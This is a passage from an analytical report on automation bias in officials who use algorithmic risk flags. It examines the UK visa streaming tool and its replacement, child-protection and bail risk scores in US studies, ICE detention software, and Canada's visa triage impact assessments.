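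Even the higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because Croydon received about twice as many Green applications as Red ones. An officer who ignored the colours and approved every application would have agreed with 68% of the Green and Red ratings.

Of the applications to settle in the UK, Croydon approved 72.22% of those rated Red and 62.5% of those rated Amber, the reverse of what you would expect from the colours. Bolt gives no counts, and these percentages could come from as few as 18 Red applications and 8 Amber ones, so the reversal may be due to chance.

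Some officers told the inspectors that the rating was usually correct but only a guide. Yet when the inspectors later disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. This is better evidence of deference than the approval rates, since the managers were treating the colour as a fact about the applicant. It is still not conclusive, because people defending a decision may use an argument that played no part in making it.

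### The flag effect

An applicant needs to know whether the rating changed the decision. The flag effect measures this:

flag effect = P(refusal with the flag) − P(refusal without the flag)

The flag effect is the refusal rate when officers see the rating minus the rate for the same files if they had not seen it. Suppose a tool rates 10,000 files Red and officers refuse 5,000 of them. If they would also have refused 5,000 without the rating, the effect is zero. If they would have refused only 4,000, the effect is 50% − 40%, or 10 percentage points, and the rating added 1,000 refusals. The agency's records show a 50% refusal rate in both cases.

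Croydon's 51% refusal rate for Red applications could occur whether the flag had no effect, a small effect or a very large one. Measuring the effect also requires the probability that officers would have refused those applications without the flag, and only decisions they make without it can supply that.

An effect can also be zero because opposite changes cancel out. A Red rating might lead officers to refuse 500 people they would otherwise have approved. The extra time they spend on Red files might turn up good evidence for 500 others they would otherwise have refused. The total would stay at 5,000, although 1,000 people would have received a different answer.

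Some of the refusals that a flag causes are correct. Automation bias is the part of the flag effect that falls on cases where the flag is wrong. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants should not receive a visa and the Red rating is wrong for the other 7,000. If 200 of the 1,000 extra refusals fall on the first group, the flag helped officers make the right decision in those cases. The remaining 800 fall on people who should have received a visa, so the flag effect among the 7,000 is about 11 percentage points.

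Even the 800 may overstate the bias. An officer who gives flags the right weight will still refuse some wrongly flagged people, because the mistake is not always apparent from the papers. Red and Amber files in the UK also received more checks, such as calls to employers. An officer who spends 18 minutes on a file is more likely to notice an untranslated document than one who spends six, and may refuse the application for that reason without trusting the rating.

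Staff at Croydon told the inspectors that when one question was temporarily deleted, the tool rated some applications Amber that it would normally have rated Green. The applicants' circumstances had not changed, so a higher refusal rate among these files would have been good evidence that the flags influenced decisions. Bolt records the extra work the mistake caused, but no comparison of refusal rates.

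### Managers checked the disagreements

Officers needed a manager's agreement before approving a Red application, and refusing a Green one also triggered a review. Managers did not have to look at decisions that matched the rating, apart from general quality checks.

The rule made agreement the easier choice. An officer unsure about a Red file could refuse it and move on to the next, or approve it and explain herself to a manager. Still, a manager with little time might reasonably start with the unusual decisions, and someone who approves a high-risk application may have missed something.

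The rule also used up the managers' time. Croydon's officers departed from the Green and Red ratings more than 3,600 times in those two months, and the office had five managers instead of the agreed eight. If the managers reviewed every departure, each reviewed about 18 a day. They told the inspectors they had been unable to randomly sample any decisions.

Officers approved about 13,070 Green applications. If they had wrongly approved just 1 in 100, they would have made about 130 omission errors, and a manager who looked only at departures from the rating would have seen none of them. The low number of known errors among approved Green files is therefore weak evidence of how many errors officers made.

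Approvals of Green applications would have been difficult to check afterward, because guidance told officers to keep no copies of the supporting documents and to justify the decision in a note instead. The inspectors examined 40 Croydon approval notes for visit visas and found 25 incomplete or generic. Officers had pasted nearly the same paragraph into 13 of them, including the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low."

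The inspectors also found a generic note on an Amber file. The applicant wanted to stay for three months at the expense of his wife, who had just over £400 in the bank. The officer's note recorded that staff had completed extra checks, but the ministry later admitted that nobody had done them. The approval may still have been right, as the ministry argued, but the note could not show why the officer approved the application.

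Bolt warned that the streaming tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for Green applications. He described this risk as confirmation bias, and recommended that the Home Office account for it in its checks on approved Green files. The Home Office rejected the recommendation. It denied that the rating determined an officer's decision, and pointed out that checks introduced in April 2017 included a daily random sample that would cover approved Green files.

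A random sample is an improvement because it can find mistakes even when the officer and the tool agree. Its value depends on how carefully managers read the files, and a manager who can see the Green rating may be biased by it too. Staffing was also still a problem. An internal review of Croydon in September 2018 found that eight managers could do only "light-touch" reviews of the work of 45 decision makers.

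### Changing the tool to match the officers

Approval rates for other groups of applicants appeared over the next few years. They varied a good deal, even for the same colour.

| Applications | Green approved | Amber approved | Red approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon visit visas, January–February 2017 | 96% | 81% | 49% |
| Croydon settlement, January–February 2017 | Not given | 63% | 72% |
| Indian applications, internal review, September 2018 | Not given | 88% | 65% |
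| African visitor visas, as officials reported in August 2019 | 99.5% | Not given | 55% |

Bolt watched an officer approve two linked Red applications after examining the evidence, and was confident that officers did not refuse Red applications automatically. He was less sure that they judged every Green application on its merits, given the near-100% approval rate, the daily targets and the limited checking. The targets and limited checking are good reasons for doubt, but the approval rate is a weaker one. If the tool gave Green ratings only to people with steady jobs and clean travel records, officers would probably approve almost all of them even without seeing the rating.

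Officials instead concluded from the Indian figures that the criteria for the ratings "could be tighter", meaning that too many good applications were receiving an Amber or Red rating. They may well have been right. But if officials keep adjusting a tool until its ratings match what officers decide, the agreement rate will rise without any change in how officers think. A later reader could mistake that rise for growing deference to the tool.

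The ministry's guidance on approval rates was inconsistent. One document warned against setting expected rates for each colour because this could lead to unconscious bias. Another said that officers should normally approve Green applications and that refusals should be "minimal" if staff were refining and using the tool properly. An officer who read the second document would have known what result her managers expected.

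### The legal challenge

In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful and to suspend it until the ministry had carried out a substantive review (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020), a summary from two of the charity's barristers, gives three main arguments: that the tool discriminated by nationality, created a feedback loop, and promoted confirmation bias among officials.

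The feedback loop came from a list of "suspect" nationalities, and applicants from listed countries automatically received a Red rating. A country could join the list because many of its citizens had been involved in "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying. More Red ratings could therefore lead to more refusals, which would help keep the country on the list. The tool could also look more accurate than it was, because past refusals helped produce the ratings that new refusals then seemed to confirm.

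As evidence of confirmation bias, the claimants relied partly on the gap between the success rates of Green and Red applications. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) gives these rates as about 99.5% and 48.59%. The first matches the 2019 figure for African visitors and the second matches the 2017 figure for Croydon, but this makes little difference because the gap within Croydon alone was about 48 percentage points.

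A gap of that size could come from officers following the colours, from the tool correctly separating strong applications from weak ones, or from closer checking of Red files. The gap would be evidence of bias only if the two groups of applicants were otherwise alike, but the tool was meant to sort applicants into groups that differed. The claimants may have been right about the officers, but they could not establish it from these figures.

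On August 3, 2020, government lawyers wrote that the ministry would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but they denied that the tool was discriminatory. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reported that the ministry announced the decision on August 4 and that it took effect on August 7. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithm. Because the ministry agreed to stop using the tool before any hearing, no judge decided whether the ratings had influenced officers.

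### The replacement

The first replacement did not use colours. Staff read each application and checked four things: recent travel to or residence in certain countries, a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's yearly income, two years of employment, and a planned stay of less than a month. Applications that met at least three were "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, while the rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. In October 2021 the ministry brought back a list of nationalities, which a minister had authorised for closer examination, and the following month it partly automated the process. It calls the result the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

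David Neal, Bolt's successor as chief inspector, examined the new system between December 2022 and January 2023 for *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). He found 41 risk profiles that sent matching applications to the complex queue. The ministry justified one by saying that about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. About 94% had not, so an officer who took "complex" to mean "probably not a genuine visitor" would usually be wrong.

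The inspectors looked for signs of such thinking in 100 randomly chosen files. In 81 they found no evidence that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written in the notes that they had taken the routing into account. Officers said this was standard wording, and the ministry added that the notes had to show that an officer of the right grade had decided the case.

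Neither number measures how much the routing influences officers. Officers cannot record an influence they have not noticed, and one who pastes in a standard sentence may have ignored the routing. The inspectors also watched officers at work, and those deciding complex cases did not appear to consider the routing. One junior officer told them, "I wouldn't waste my time looking". These observations are somewhat better evidence, though people may work more carefully while an inspector is watching, and the complex queue is itself a flag.

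One manager said that routing influenced decisions less under the new system than under the old one, in which "red was refuse and green was issue". This description of the old system was not literally true, since Croydon approved nearly half of its Red applications. But it shows that at least one manager had understood the colours as instructions, which the ministry had denied in 2017.

The new system also produces a kind of override figure, because junior officers can send a non-complex application they doubt to the complex queue. Officers re-routed 529, or about 15%, of the 3,620 visit applications that arrived on November 1, 2022 and were initially classed as non-complex. Disagreeing was again harder than agreeing. Re-routed files did not count towards the officer's daily target of 40 to 50 decisions, and about two-thirds of them took more than 15 working days, compared with about 7% of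 the files that stayed non-complex.

Even with these disincentives, a 15% override rate is not clear evidence of independent judgment, because it includes overrides made for different kinds of reasons. Junior officers told the inspectors that they used their knowledge of the risk profiles when deciding what to re-route, and one described an instinct to pass on any file that matched about three of the indicators. An officer who does this overrides the computer's routing but applies the same kind of rule from memory. Other officers said they re-routed files because staff had entered information wrongly, which is a good reason to override a flag.

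Managers were now supposed to review 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions every day, so the policy no longer singled out decisions that went against the flag. Neal found that the number of reviews in practice depended on how many managers were available. The Home Office replied that it had already implemented four of his five recommendations, including one to improve these checks.

The ministry still uses CARS. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that it sent 896,185 visit applications, or 21.2%, to the complex queue from January 2024 to June 2025. Officers and managers again insisted that they considered every application on its merits. Tuckett agreed that the system saved effort, but noted that the routing affects how much scrutiny an application receives and that the risk profiles remain secret.

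It also shows how hard it would be to establish which flags are wrong. The profiles draw on asylum claims by people who had received visas and on refusals for deception, such as using false documents. They contain no data on overstaying, because the ministry's records of who has left the country are too unreliable. Even perfect records would cover only people who received a visa, and nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have gone home on time.

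### How the same rate can hide different behaviour

Officers can agree with a tool often without deferring to it. Suppose a tool and an officer are each correct in 95% of cases and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%, so they will agree in 90.5%, even if the officer never sees the tool's answer. An agency that reports 90% agreement may have officers who copy the tool, or officers who are good at the same task.

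Officers can override a flag often and still be strongly influenced by it. If they approve half of all Red applications, they override the flag as often as they follow it. But if they would have approved 90% of the same applications without the flag, it has raised the refusal rate from 10% to 50%. The frequent overrides may mean only that the tool flags far too many people.

The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether officers override the right flags. Imagine two officers who each receive 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong. The first overrides exactly those 100. The second overrides 100 correct flags and follows all the wrong ones. Both have an agreement rate of 90%, although the first has made no mistakes and the second has made 200.

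The average can also hide selective adherence. An officer who overrides 60% of the flags on retired couples and 20% of those on an equal number of young single men has an override rate of 40%, which would look like independent judgment in most reports. An agency would need to know, for each group, how often the officer overrides flags and how often the flags are wrong. If more of the flags on retired couples are wrong, the officer may be right to override them more often.

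Setting a minimum override rate would not solve the problem. An officer who has to disagree with one flag in ten can meet the target by choosing the files where an override is quickest to justify, and still follow the flag on a scanned bank statement she has not had time to read.

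## Field studies in which the flag was wrong, random or withheld

Agencies seldom arrange for officials to decide the same kind of case with and without a flag. But planned trials, software faults and policy changes have let researchers compare the two among officials doing their real jobs in child protection, bail, sentencing and immigration detention.

In a randomized trial, officials see the flag in some cases, chosen at random, and not in the rest. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a clear difference in decisions must come from the flag. The comparison assumes that showing the flag in one case does not affect decisions in others. But officials may learn from the flags they see which features the tool picks out, and start looking for those features in every file. The trial would then understate the flag's effect.

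Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a tool's threshold. Suppose a tool marks everyone with 14 or more points as high risk. People with 13 points and people with 14 are nearly the same, so if officials treat them very differently, the mark is probably the reason. This assumes that nothing else changes at 14 points and that nobody adjusts the points to move someone across the threshold. The result may not hold for people far from the threshold, such as those with 3 points or 20.

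An accidental error that gives some people the wrong flag can serve the same purpose if the people it affects are otherwise like those it doesn't affect. Software faults often don't meet this condition, because they tend to affect a particular kind of record.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the removal score reached 18, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker could decline it only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some family information, so some scores were wrong.

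*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* analyses 11,802 calls in which workers were free to choose whether to investigate. They investigated about 45% of all calls, 66% of those marked mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. Workers therefore recognised some of the mistakes, but it is unclear how many investigations the mistaken marks caused, because nobody knows what workers would have done about the same families without them.

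Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. These choices look sensible in hindsight, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

The researchers looked for a similar pattern where the score was too high, and found it only in the highest range. Below that range, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose equally high scores were correct. Many of the errors were small, which may be why workers missed them. Still, these results are much better evidence that workers avoid omission errors than that they avoid commission errors, which send an investigator to a family that doesn't need one.

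The type of fault probably helped workers recognize scores that were too low. It removed parts of a family's history from the calculation, but workers had heard the call and could still look up that history in the county's database. A long record would obviously contradict a low score. This also means that the underestimated families differed from other families with the same displayed score, so the gap between 60% and 30% shows only that workers used other information and does not measure the flag's effect.

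A better comparison is between families whose correct scores called for a mandatory investigation but whose displayed scores differed. Workers investigated about the same share of these families whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Yet the investigation rate for such families had risen from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool, which is odd if the displayed score made no difference. Perhaps the families whose displayed scores had the largest errors also had the most worrying histories, and workers would have investigated them anyway.

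The study was possible because the county admitted the fault and had kept the scores its workers saw. The researchers could recalculate the correct scores, but without those records they could not have reconstructed the wrong ones.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also describes a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

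### A score shown at random to child-protection teams

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide each weekday morning which child protection reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for others. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not take the new allegation into account.

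The trial assigned whole households at random, and each family stayed in its group if it was reported again. This avoided a problem in an earlier trial at another agency, where Fitzpatrick and colleagues had randomized by team and day. Families in that trial could receive a score one time and none the next, which makes it harder to compare children's later outcomes between the groups.

Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but they did not investigate high-scoring families more often than teams without the score did. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 30%.

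But the children whose teams could see the score seem to have done better. They had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although that difference could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six components in advance but not how to combine them, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

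Scores can help even if teams do not follow them. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Meeting notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes slightly more often when the score was available. The teams appear to have investigated different families, but not more of them.

Seeing the score may also have weakened a prior belief among the teams. When they couldn't see it, they investigated Black children with below-average risk scores far more often than other children with similar scores. The gap almost disappeared when they could. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what selective adherence would produce.

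The trial is less informative about automation bias, because nobody gave the teams wrong scores. The teams also had good reason to think for themselves, since their training included examples in which following the score would have been a mistake, and they knew the score was not based on the allegation they were assessing.

### A score shown at random to judges

A trial in four Utah counties seems closer to visa work, because judges made the first decision about bail from an electronic file, without a hearing. The file contained the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and judges could search for a criminal record. For a randomly chosen group of defendants, judges also saw the Public Safety Assessment, which turns age and eight facts about criminal history into risk scores and a recommendation.

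*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from this trial. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they could not see the assessment and 23.6% when they could. The researchers knew the recommendation even when the judge did not, so their figures also allow a separate comparison for each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Release rate when hidden from the judge | Release rate when shown to the judge |
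|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Anything stricter | 15% | 16% |

Seeing a recommendation to release someone raised the release rate by about 8 percentage points. Seeing a stricter recommendation made almost no difference on average, and the sample is large enough to make a fall of more than two points unlikely. But judges already refused simple release to about 85% of these defendants without seeing the recommendation, so an adverse flag could change more decisions in an office that approves most people.

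The judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 48% of cases when they saw it and about 42% when they did not, so most of the agreement would have happened without the tool.

The Utah courts supplied records of later arrests and everything the judges had seen, including the arresting officers' statements. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) is about an earlier trial of the same assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. That trial had only one judge, so it is hard to know whether its results apply to other judges.

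### Recommendations that changed on a fixed date

Kentucky's bail judges had access to each defendant's risk level before the state recommended how to use it. A court employee phoned the judge within a day of the arrest, described the case, and could mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high). The judge decided within a few minutes. From June 8, 2011, state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a short reason, such as "flight risk".

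Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Albright also compared people just below the 14-point cutoff for high risk with people just above it. That comparison alone would have combined the effect of the recommendation with the effect of the word "high", which judges could hear both before and after the change in June 2011. Subtracting the gap between the two groups before the change removes the effect of the word, as long as nothing else changed for only one of the groups at that time.

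The law also made judges consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases and adjusted the results accordingly. Near the threshold, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points even for defendants who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, though a judge hardly needed a tool to see that they were low risk. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame it if someone commits a crime after release. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* similarly reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterward.

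These results show that a recommendation can change an official's decision without adding any new information. Automation bias is one possible explanation, but a judge may also think it proper to follow a recommendation that the legislature has written into law, or may follow a tool for fear of blame without trusting it. A defendant would notice no difference, but the remedies differ, since warning judges about overtrust would do little to change the decisions of those who fear blame.

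Virginia judges received risk scores and recommendations when sentencing people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the judges changed their sentences in response but systematically departed from the recommendations. The state had no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. An earlier version of the study found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. It also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, a change that a six-month trial could miss.

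Averages also conceal how much judges differ. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) describes "tremendous variation" in how closely individual judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed the recommendations, and reports little or no effect on incarceration in either state. This is compatible with Albright's findings, which concern the first bail decision, because incarceration also depends on later court decisions.

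The most relevant natural experiment for immigration screening comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation. Its risk software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the software then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

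*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made shortly before and after the change. The comparison assumes that the people ICE arrested did not suddenly become more dangerous and that no other new policy took effect at the same time. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, so about half of the people whom officers would otherwise have released stayed in detention.

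Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release people, but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. After June 2017, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the software's advice. The edit to the software halved the number of releases, although deportation officers may formally have made every final custody decision, as an ICE spokesperson told Vice (*ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*).

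It is less clear why officers went along with it. They may have trusted the software, or they may have understood that management wanted more detention. ICE changed the software's flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations. The data did not include nationality or race, which ruled out any test of selective adherence.

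Officers also influenced the software. *The Human Factor* found that ICE made its scoring rules more punitive in later versions to accommodate officers and supervisors who had rejected lenient results. As with the UK's visa ratings, later agreement between officers and the software might therefore partly reflect changes to the software.

### What refused applicants would have done

Nobody learns whether a refused visitor would have left on time. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only for people who received a particular decision. Researchers can still measure how the flag affects decisions, because that requires only the decisions, but it is hard to establish whether the extra refusals were mistakes.

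Albright notes that if a judge detains someone, nobody can check whether the detention was necessary, while a mistaken release may lead to a new crime that everyone can see. Similarly, an officer who refuses good applicants because of wrong flags gets no evidence against the flags, and may come to trust them more.

Grimon and Mills avoided much of this problem by using hospital records, which covered children's injuries whether or not anyone had investigated their families. Immigration agencies have no equivalent source, because a person who never enters a country cannot overstay there.

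Another approach is to compare people who had similar files but received different decisions. This works only if the files contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Imai and colleagues could make a good case for that assumption in Utah, because the judges never met the defendants and the researchers had the same papers as the judges. It would be harder to defend if an officer had interviewed the applicant or noticed something without recording it.

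If cases reach judges more or less at random, researchers can also use the cases of the most lenient judges, who release almost everyone, to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for measuring the value of overrides when some outcomes are missing, and found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

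The results from Allegheny County seem to conflict with this, but they come from a different situation. Workers there often had good reason to depart from the score, because the scores were broken and the workers could see information that the calculation had lost. A judge who overrides a working tool on a hunch does not have those reasons. Visa offices would struggle to use this method, because triage deliberately sends different kinds of applications to different officers.

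*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and Imai and colleagues both use randomization to solve part of this problem. Because the Utah defendants were randomly assigned to the two groups, about the same share of each group would have avoided rearrest if judges had released everyone. The published percentages imply the following numbers for every 1,000 defendants.

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment | Difference |
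|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 183 | 236 | +53 |
| Of these, not rearrested within two years | 161 | 206 | +45 |
| Of these, rearrested within two years | 22 | 30 | +8 |

For every 1,000 people, showing judges the assessment led them to release about 45 more who committed no new crime and about 8 more who did. This implies that about 45 per 1,000 in the group judged without the assessment received a stricter decision than they needed, though nobody can identify them individually. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against new crime. Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of weights, and the preferred option changed with them.

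The same subtraction would work for visas. Suppose an agency hid the flag on 5,000 randomly chosen flagged applications and showed it on another 5,000. If 2,850 people in the first group received a visa and left on time, but only 2,400 in the second, showing the flag would have reduced the number of genuine visitors admitted by about 450. The agency could calculate this without knowing what refused applicants would have done, but it would need to know who had left the country, which the UK's unreliable departure records would make difficult.

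### How far the results apply to visa officers

None of these studies took place in a visa office, and the most reassuring ones come from settings that differ from visa offices in important ways. Allegheny's hotline workers had heard the call and could check the family's record. Colorado's teams discussed each report together, and about a quarter of their discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. The benefits to children appeared almost entirely in the more complex cases, including those that took longest to discuss. UK visa officers in Istanbul had little more than three minutes for each decision at the busiest time.

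Utah's judges, who worked alone from a file, and Kentucky's, who decided within minutes over the phone, are closer comparisons for visa officers. Both groups moved towards lenient recommendations but still departed from many of them. But judges are unusually independent. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may have followed detention recommendations so closely because they answer to supervisors. Visa officers also have managers, and in Croydon they needed a manager's agreement to approve a Red application, so in this respect they are probably more like ICE officers than judges.

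Visa officers also have fewer chances to discover that a flag was wrong. A hotline worker may hear about the same family again, and a judge may see a defendant return to court, but an officer who refuses a tourist will usually hear nothing more unless the tourist applies again or challenges the decision. Virginia's judges seem to have relied less on their tool over time. Visa officers would not necessarily do the same, since they see less evidence that might lead them to distrust theirs.

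Visible adverse flags therefore probably change some visa decisions, but the effect could be anywhere between the near-zero result in Utah and the large one at ICE. The Colorado and Utah trials also tested only the effect of showing officials a score, so a similar trial in a visa office would not detect refusals caused by the queue a file was in.

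## Agencies' own published assessments: Canada's visa triage

Where nobody has run a trial, the public must rely largely on what an agency publishes about its own system. IRCC, Canada's immigration department, has published an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the software that sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad. The department says there that officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis of a file. This would be a strong safeguard against automation bias if it worked as described, because an officer cannot defer to a rating she knows nothing about.

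### How the software sorts applications

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) draws on government documents and interviews with officials to explain how the system worked for China and India. Of the 198 officials Nalbandian approached, 89% declined to be interviewed, many because they feared sharing confidential information.

The system first checks each application against rules written by experienced visa officers. The rules flag signs that an applicant is more likely to be ineligible or inadmissible, such as a criminal record, and files that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. Any application that matches a rule goes to an officer for ordinary processing. The rest go through a decision tree built from past decisions, which sorts them into three tiers. The system approves the eligibility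 of everyone in Tier 1, and officers decide everything else, including all refusals.

*Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC* (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019), a presentation on the pilot, gives the share of online applications from China that took each path. The shares total 101% because of rounding.

| Path | Share of applications | Who decides eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Matched an officer-written rule | 38% | Officer |
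| Tier 1 (low complexity) | 40% | System |
| Tier 2 (medium complexity) | 11% | Officer |
| Tier 3 (high complexity) | 12% | Officer |

A Tier 1 file took 52 seconds to process, compared with 6 minutes 48 seconds for a low-risk file before the pilot. The department's claim that routine files are 87% faster comes from this comparison, though it is unclear whether the 52 seconds include the admissibility check. A senior manager approved the officer-written rules and became the official decision-maker for every eligibility approval the system issues.

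### How the assessment arrives at its score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The secretariat sets administrative rules for federal departments, and each department fills in the questionnaire about its own system. The answers carry points, and the total determines an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). The visitor-visa system is at level 2. Das and colleagues, who read its completed questionnaire closely, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation.

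In its assessment of its work-permit tools, which are also at level 2, IRCC gave them a score of 52. Questions about data contributed 22 points, partly because the tools use personal information and connect to other computer systems. Five questions about effects on people and the environment contributed only one point each, because the department answered "little to no impact" to all five.

The department also answered that the stakes of work-permit decisions are very high, which added four points. It explained the low impact by saying that the tools only sort applications and approve eligibility, so they cause no negative effects themselves. That is true only if the sorting does not influence the officers who refuse people. The score therefore depends on the assumption that automation bias is not a problem, which is one of the things an assessment ought to investigate. Das and colleagues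 found similar reasoning in the visitor-visa assessment, which also rates the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact".

The work-permit tools earned another 35 points for safeguards. IRCC got one of these for having a process to log overrides, but it did not have to report how many overrides there had been or whether they were right. The department said it had procedures to test its data for bias and had analysed the data for effects by gender and other characteristics. It also said that neither the procedures nor the analysis was public, but withholding them did not change the score.

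The visitor-visa assessment has the same weakness. It mentions testing for gender bias, but Das and colleagues found little in it about nationality or wealth, which applicants worry about most. The department could probably publish some of this material. According to IRCC's 2026 briefing note for the minister, the department published a peer review and an analysis by gender and other characteristics for a tool that handles work permits under International Experience Canada, a youth exchange programme.

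The rules reproduced in IRCC's work-permit assessment allow a Level 2 system to decide without direct human involvement. The department's promise that officers make every refusal is its own policy, which is stricter than Level 2 requires. For training, Level 2 requires only documentation of the system's design and functions, so a department can comply without testing how officers respond to the system.

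The levels also do little to distinguish one tool from another. In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to Parliament, IRCC listed seven assessments, all at level 2. In *Fair Process*, a law thesis, Tao (2025) counted 11 IRCC assessments among the 26 that federal departments had published, and IRCC had scored all 11 as medium impact. The tools assessed include some that only approve eligibility and one, for Ukrainians fleeing the war, that could make the final approval.

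### What the peer review examined

Systems at level 2 or above need a peer review, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). For visitor visas, IRCC relies on a review that the National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out in 2018, before the first model went into use.

The reviewers examined how IRCC had built and tested the model. They considered, among other problems, the fairly small share of refusals in past decisions. If officers had approved 90 of every 100 applicants, a model that approved everyone would match their decisions 90% of the time but identify none of the refusals. A common solution is to train the model on only some of the approvals, so that refusals make up more of the training data. The reviewers examined this technique and the sample IRCC had kept for checking the results, and endorsed a plan to retrain the model every three months.

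They praised the decision tree because people can read its rules, but suggested that IRCC also try more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. An official who had worked on the system told Nalbandian that a less transparent model would not have performed much better.

Das and colleagues note that the review was mainly about modelling, not how officers make decisions. It could show that the model predicted officers' decisions well, but not whether officers would treat the same application differently once the model had sorted it, because the model had not yet sorted any.

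The 2018 review is also older than the models now in use, which date from January 2022 or later. It predates the federal rules on automated decisions too, and IRCC's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in those rules. Nalbandian objects that the research council belongs to the same government as IRCC, and she recommends an outside reviewer. The rules for level 2 explicitly allow a federal expert, so her criticism applies to the rules as much as to the department.

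### Whether officers can work out the tier

Canadian officers handling visitor visas should not see a label like the Red rating that British officers could see, but they may be able to infer a good deal from how a file reaches them.

Tier 1 status cannot really be hidden from officers. The system has already approved these applicants' eligibility, and Nalbandian reports that officers had instructions not to reconsider it unless something came up while they checked admissibility or the passport. Officers have to know about the approval to follow that instruction.

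If officers can recognise the files a tool approved, they can usually recognise the ones it did not. According to the briefing for the minister, IRCC trains officers not to refuse an application just because a tool did not approve it. This suggests that the department expects some officers to notice a missing approval and wrongly treat it as a reason to refuse. However, the training covers several tools, including some that show officers the triage result, so it does not prove that visitor-visa officers can tell which files were approved.

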